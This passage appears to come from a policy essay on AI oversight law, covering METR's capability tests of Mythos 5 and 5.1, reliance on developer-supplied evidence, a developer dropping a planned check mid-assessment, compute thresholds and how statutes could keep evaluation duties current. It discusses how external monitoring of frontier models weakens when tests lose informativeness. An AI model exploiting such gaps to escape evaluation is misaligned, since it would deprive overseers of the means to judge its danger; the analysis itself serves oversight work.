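METR's own tests show how quickly the fourth duty can fail. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and said it would need more hard tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fit earlier trends and partly because Anthropic had supplied a little extra evidence.

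By September METR was relying less on its own tests. For Mythos 5.1, it used them only to supplement background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another METR study of public models published in November, reaches the conclusion in its title and adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

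As tests become less informative, reviewers depend more on what the developer tells them, and a legal right of access becomes more valuable. A developer can reduce voluntary access without warning. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the embedded assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion and could not insist on finishing. For the investigation of the break-ins, Anthropic has agreed to two terms that would be good to write into a statute. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff may share confidential information.

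Computing thresholds become outdated more gradually. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A newcomer that would need 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train a dangerous model today would need 8 × 10^25 next year, which is below California's threshold of 10^26. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or national governments object within a few months. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

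Lawmakers can still use some numbers. They can put a lasting duty in the statute, such as testing for dangerous abilities with methods that can still distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, and let an agency update the list of accepted tests every few months. The agency would need to keep some of the test questions secret so that developers could not train for them. Fixed technical rules also make sense for requirements that don't change with the model, such as a rule that a sealed test network must have no route to the internet.

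Duties to plan and manage safety have the opposite weakness. They can stay in force for decades without revealing whether a particular model is dangerous. An AI agency that requires a safety management system should specify before inspections what evidence would count as failure, such as a serious fault left unresolved for 60 days. Otherwise, its results could be as vague as those of the FDA's first appraisals.
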